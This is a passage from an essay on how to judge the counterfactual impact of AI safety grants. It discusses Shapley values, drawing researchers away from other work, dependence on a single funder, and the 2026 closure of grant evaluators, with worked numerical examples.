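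*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* nevertheless calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactuals where people cooperate. The strongest case for this view is that funders deal with each other repeatedly. A funder that always treats the others' money as fixed may lead them to give less next year, so their choices are not fully fixed. Even then, the funder could include those reactions in its estimate of counterfactual impact. Shapley values are more useful for annual reports, where several organisations describe the same success and a donor might otherwise count it more than once.

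### Hiring people away from other work

Job placements raise the same problem of credit. Sempere imagined an organisation with a job worth 100 points and seven equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. No applicant has any counterfactual impact, because another could fill the post. Sempere gave the organisation a Shapley value of 85.71 and each applicant 2.38, but those figures are for six applicants, and the correct values for seven are 87.5 and about 1.8. If a funder trains an eighth applicant, that person gets a Shapley value of about 1.4 even though the training changed nothing. A training grant helps fill such a job only if good applicants are scarce or the new one is better than the rest.

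When good people are scarce, a grant can take them from other work that matters. Suppose a grant lets a new group hire a researcher whose work there will be worth 80 points a year, up from 60 at her old laboratory. If the laboratory can't replace her, the field gains 20 points a year. If it replaces her with someone who produces 50 there and would have produced 20 elsewhere, the field gains another 30, for a total of 50. But if her work at the new group turns out to be worth only 50 and nobody replaces her, the field loses 10, even though the new group will still report a successful hire.

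People in AI safety disagree about where the field's staff would do the most good. Bergal thinks that many of the marginal hires at groups such as Apollo, Redwood and METR could achieve more by founding or helping to lead an organisation that brings in new talent. If she is right, a grant that helps those groups expand also draws some people away from more useful work. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood didn't know how many of these hires could do what Bergal suggests, but thought that those who could should strongly consider it. Bergal acknowledged that she had no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work, and her own team funds the kind she favours.

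She also said that bringing people into the field can do direct harm. A programme can misrepresent important ideas to a wide audience, put off people who would have been sympathetic, or give influence to someone who makes the field worse. Her best guess was that the benefits had been much larger than the harms, even allowing for Sam Bankman-Fried.

### Depending on one funder

A large grant can also leave an organisation more fragile. Suppose a group of four people would produce 40 points a year for five years without the grant, or 200 in total. With it, the group grows to ten people and produces 90 a year, or 450 in total. If the funder leaves after two years and the group has to close, it will have produced only 180. With a 50% chance of closure, the grant adds an expected 115 points instead of 250. The grant still does more good than harm unless closure is more than about 93% likely.

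Dependence on a funder can also change what a group works on. In the Fast Grants survey, 78% of scientists said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked. Those scientists mostly relied on conventional research funding, so the figure may not apply to AI safety. But a group with a single funder has a similar reason to propose what the funder wants. This is useful if the funder's judgement is better than the group's and harmful if it is worse.

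Funders of small grants can also close. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that since 2023 the fund had relied on two others to choose its grants, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. Both were closing in 2026. Giving What We Can approached eight evaluators it could assess as replacements, but only one, which specialises in nuclear weapons policy, was ready that year. At least part of the money donated from October onwards will therefore wait until further evaluations finish in early 2027. An applicant who needs a stipend sooner may take another job.
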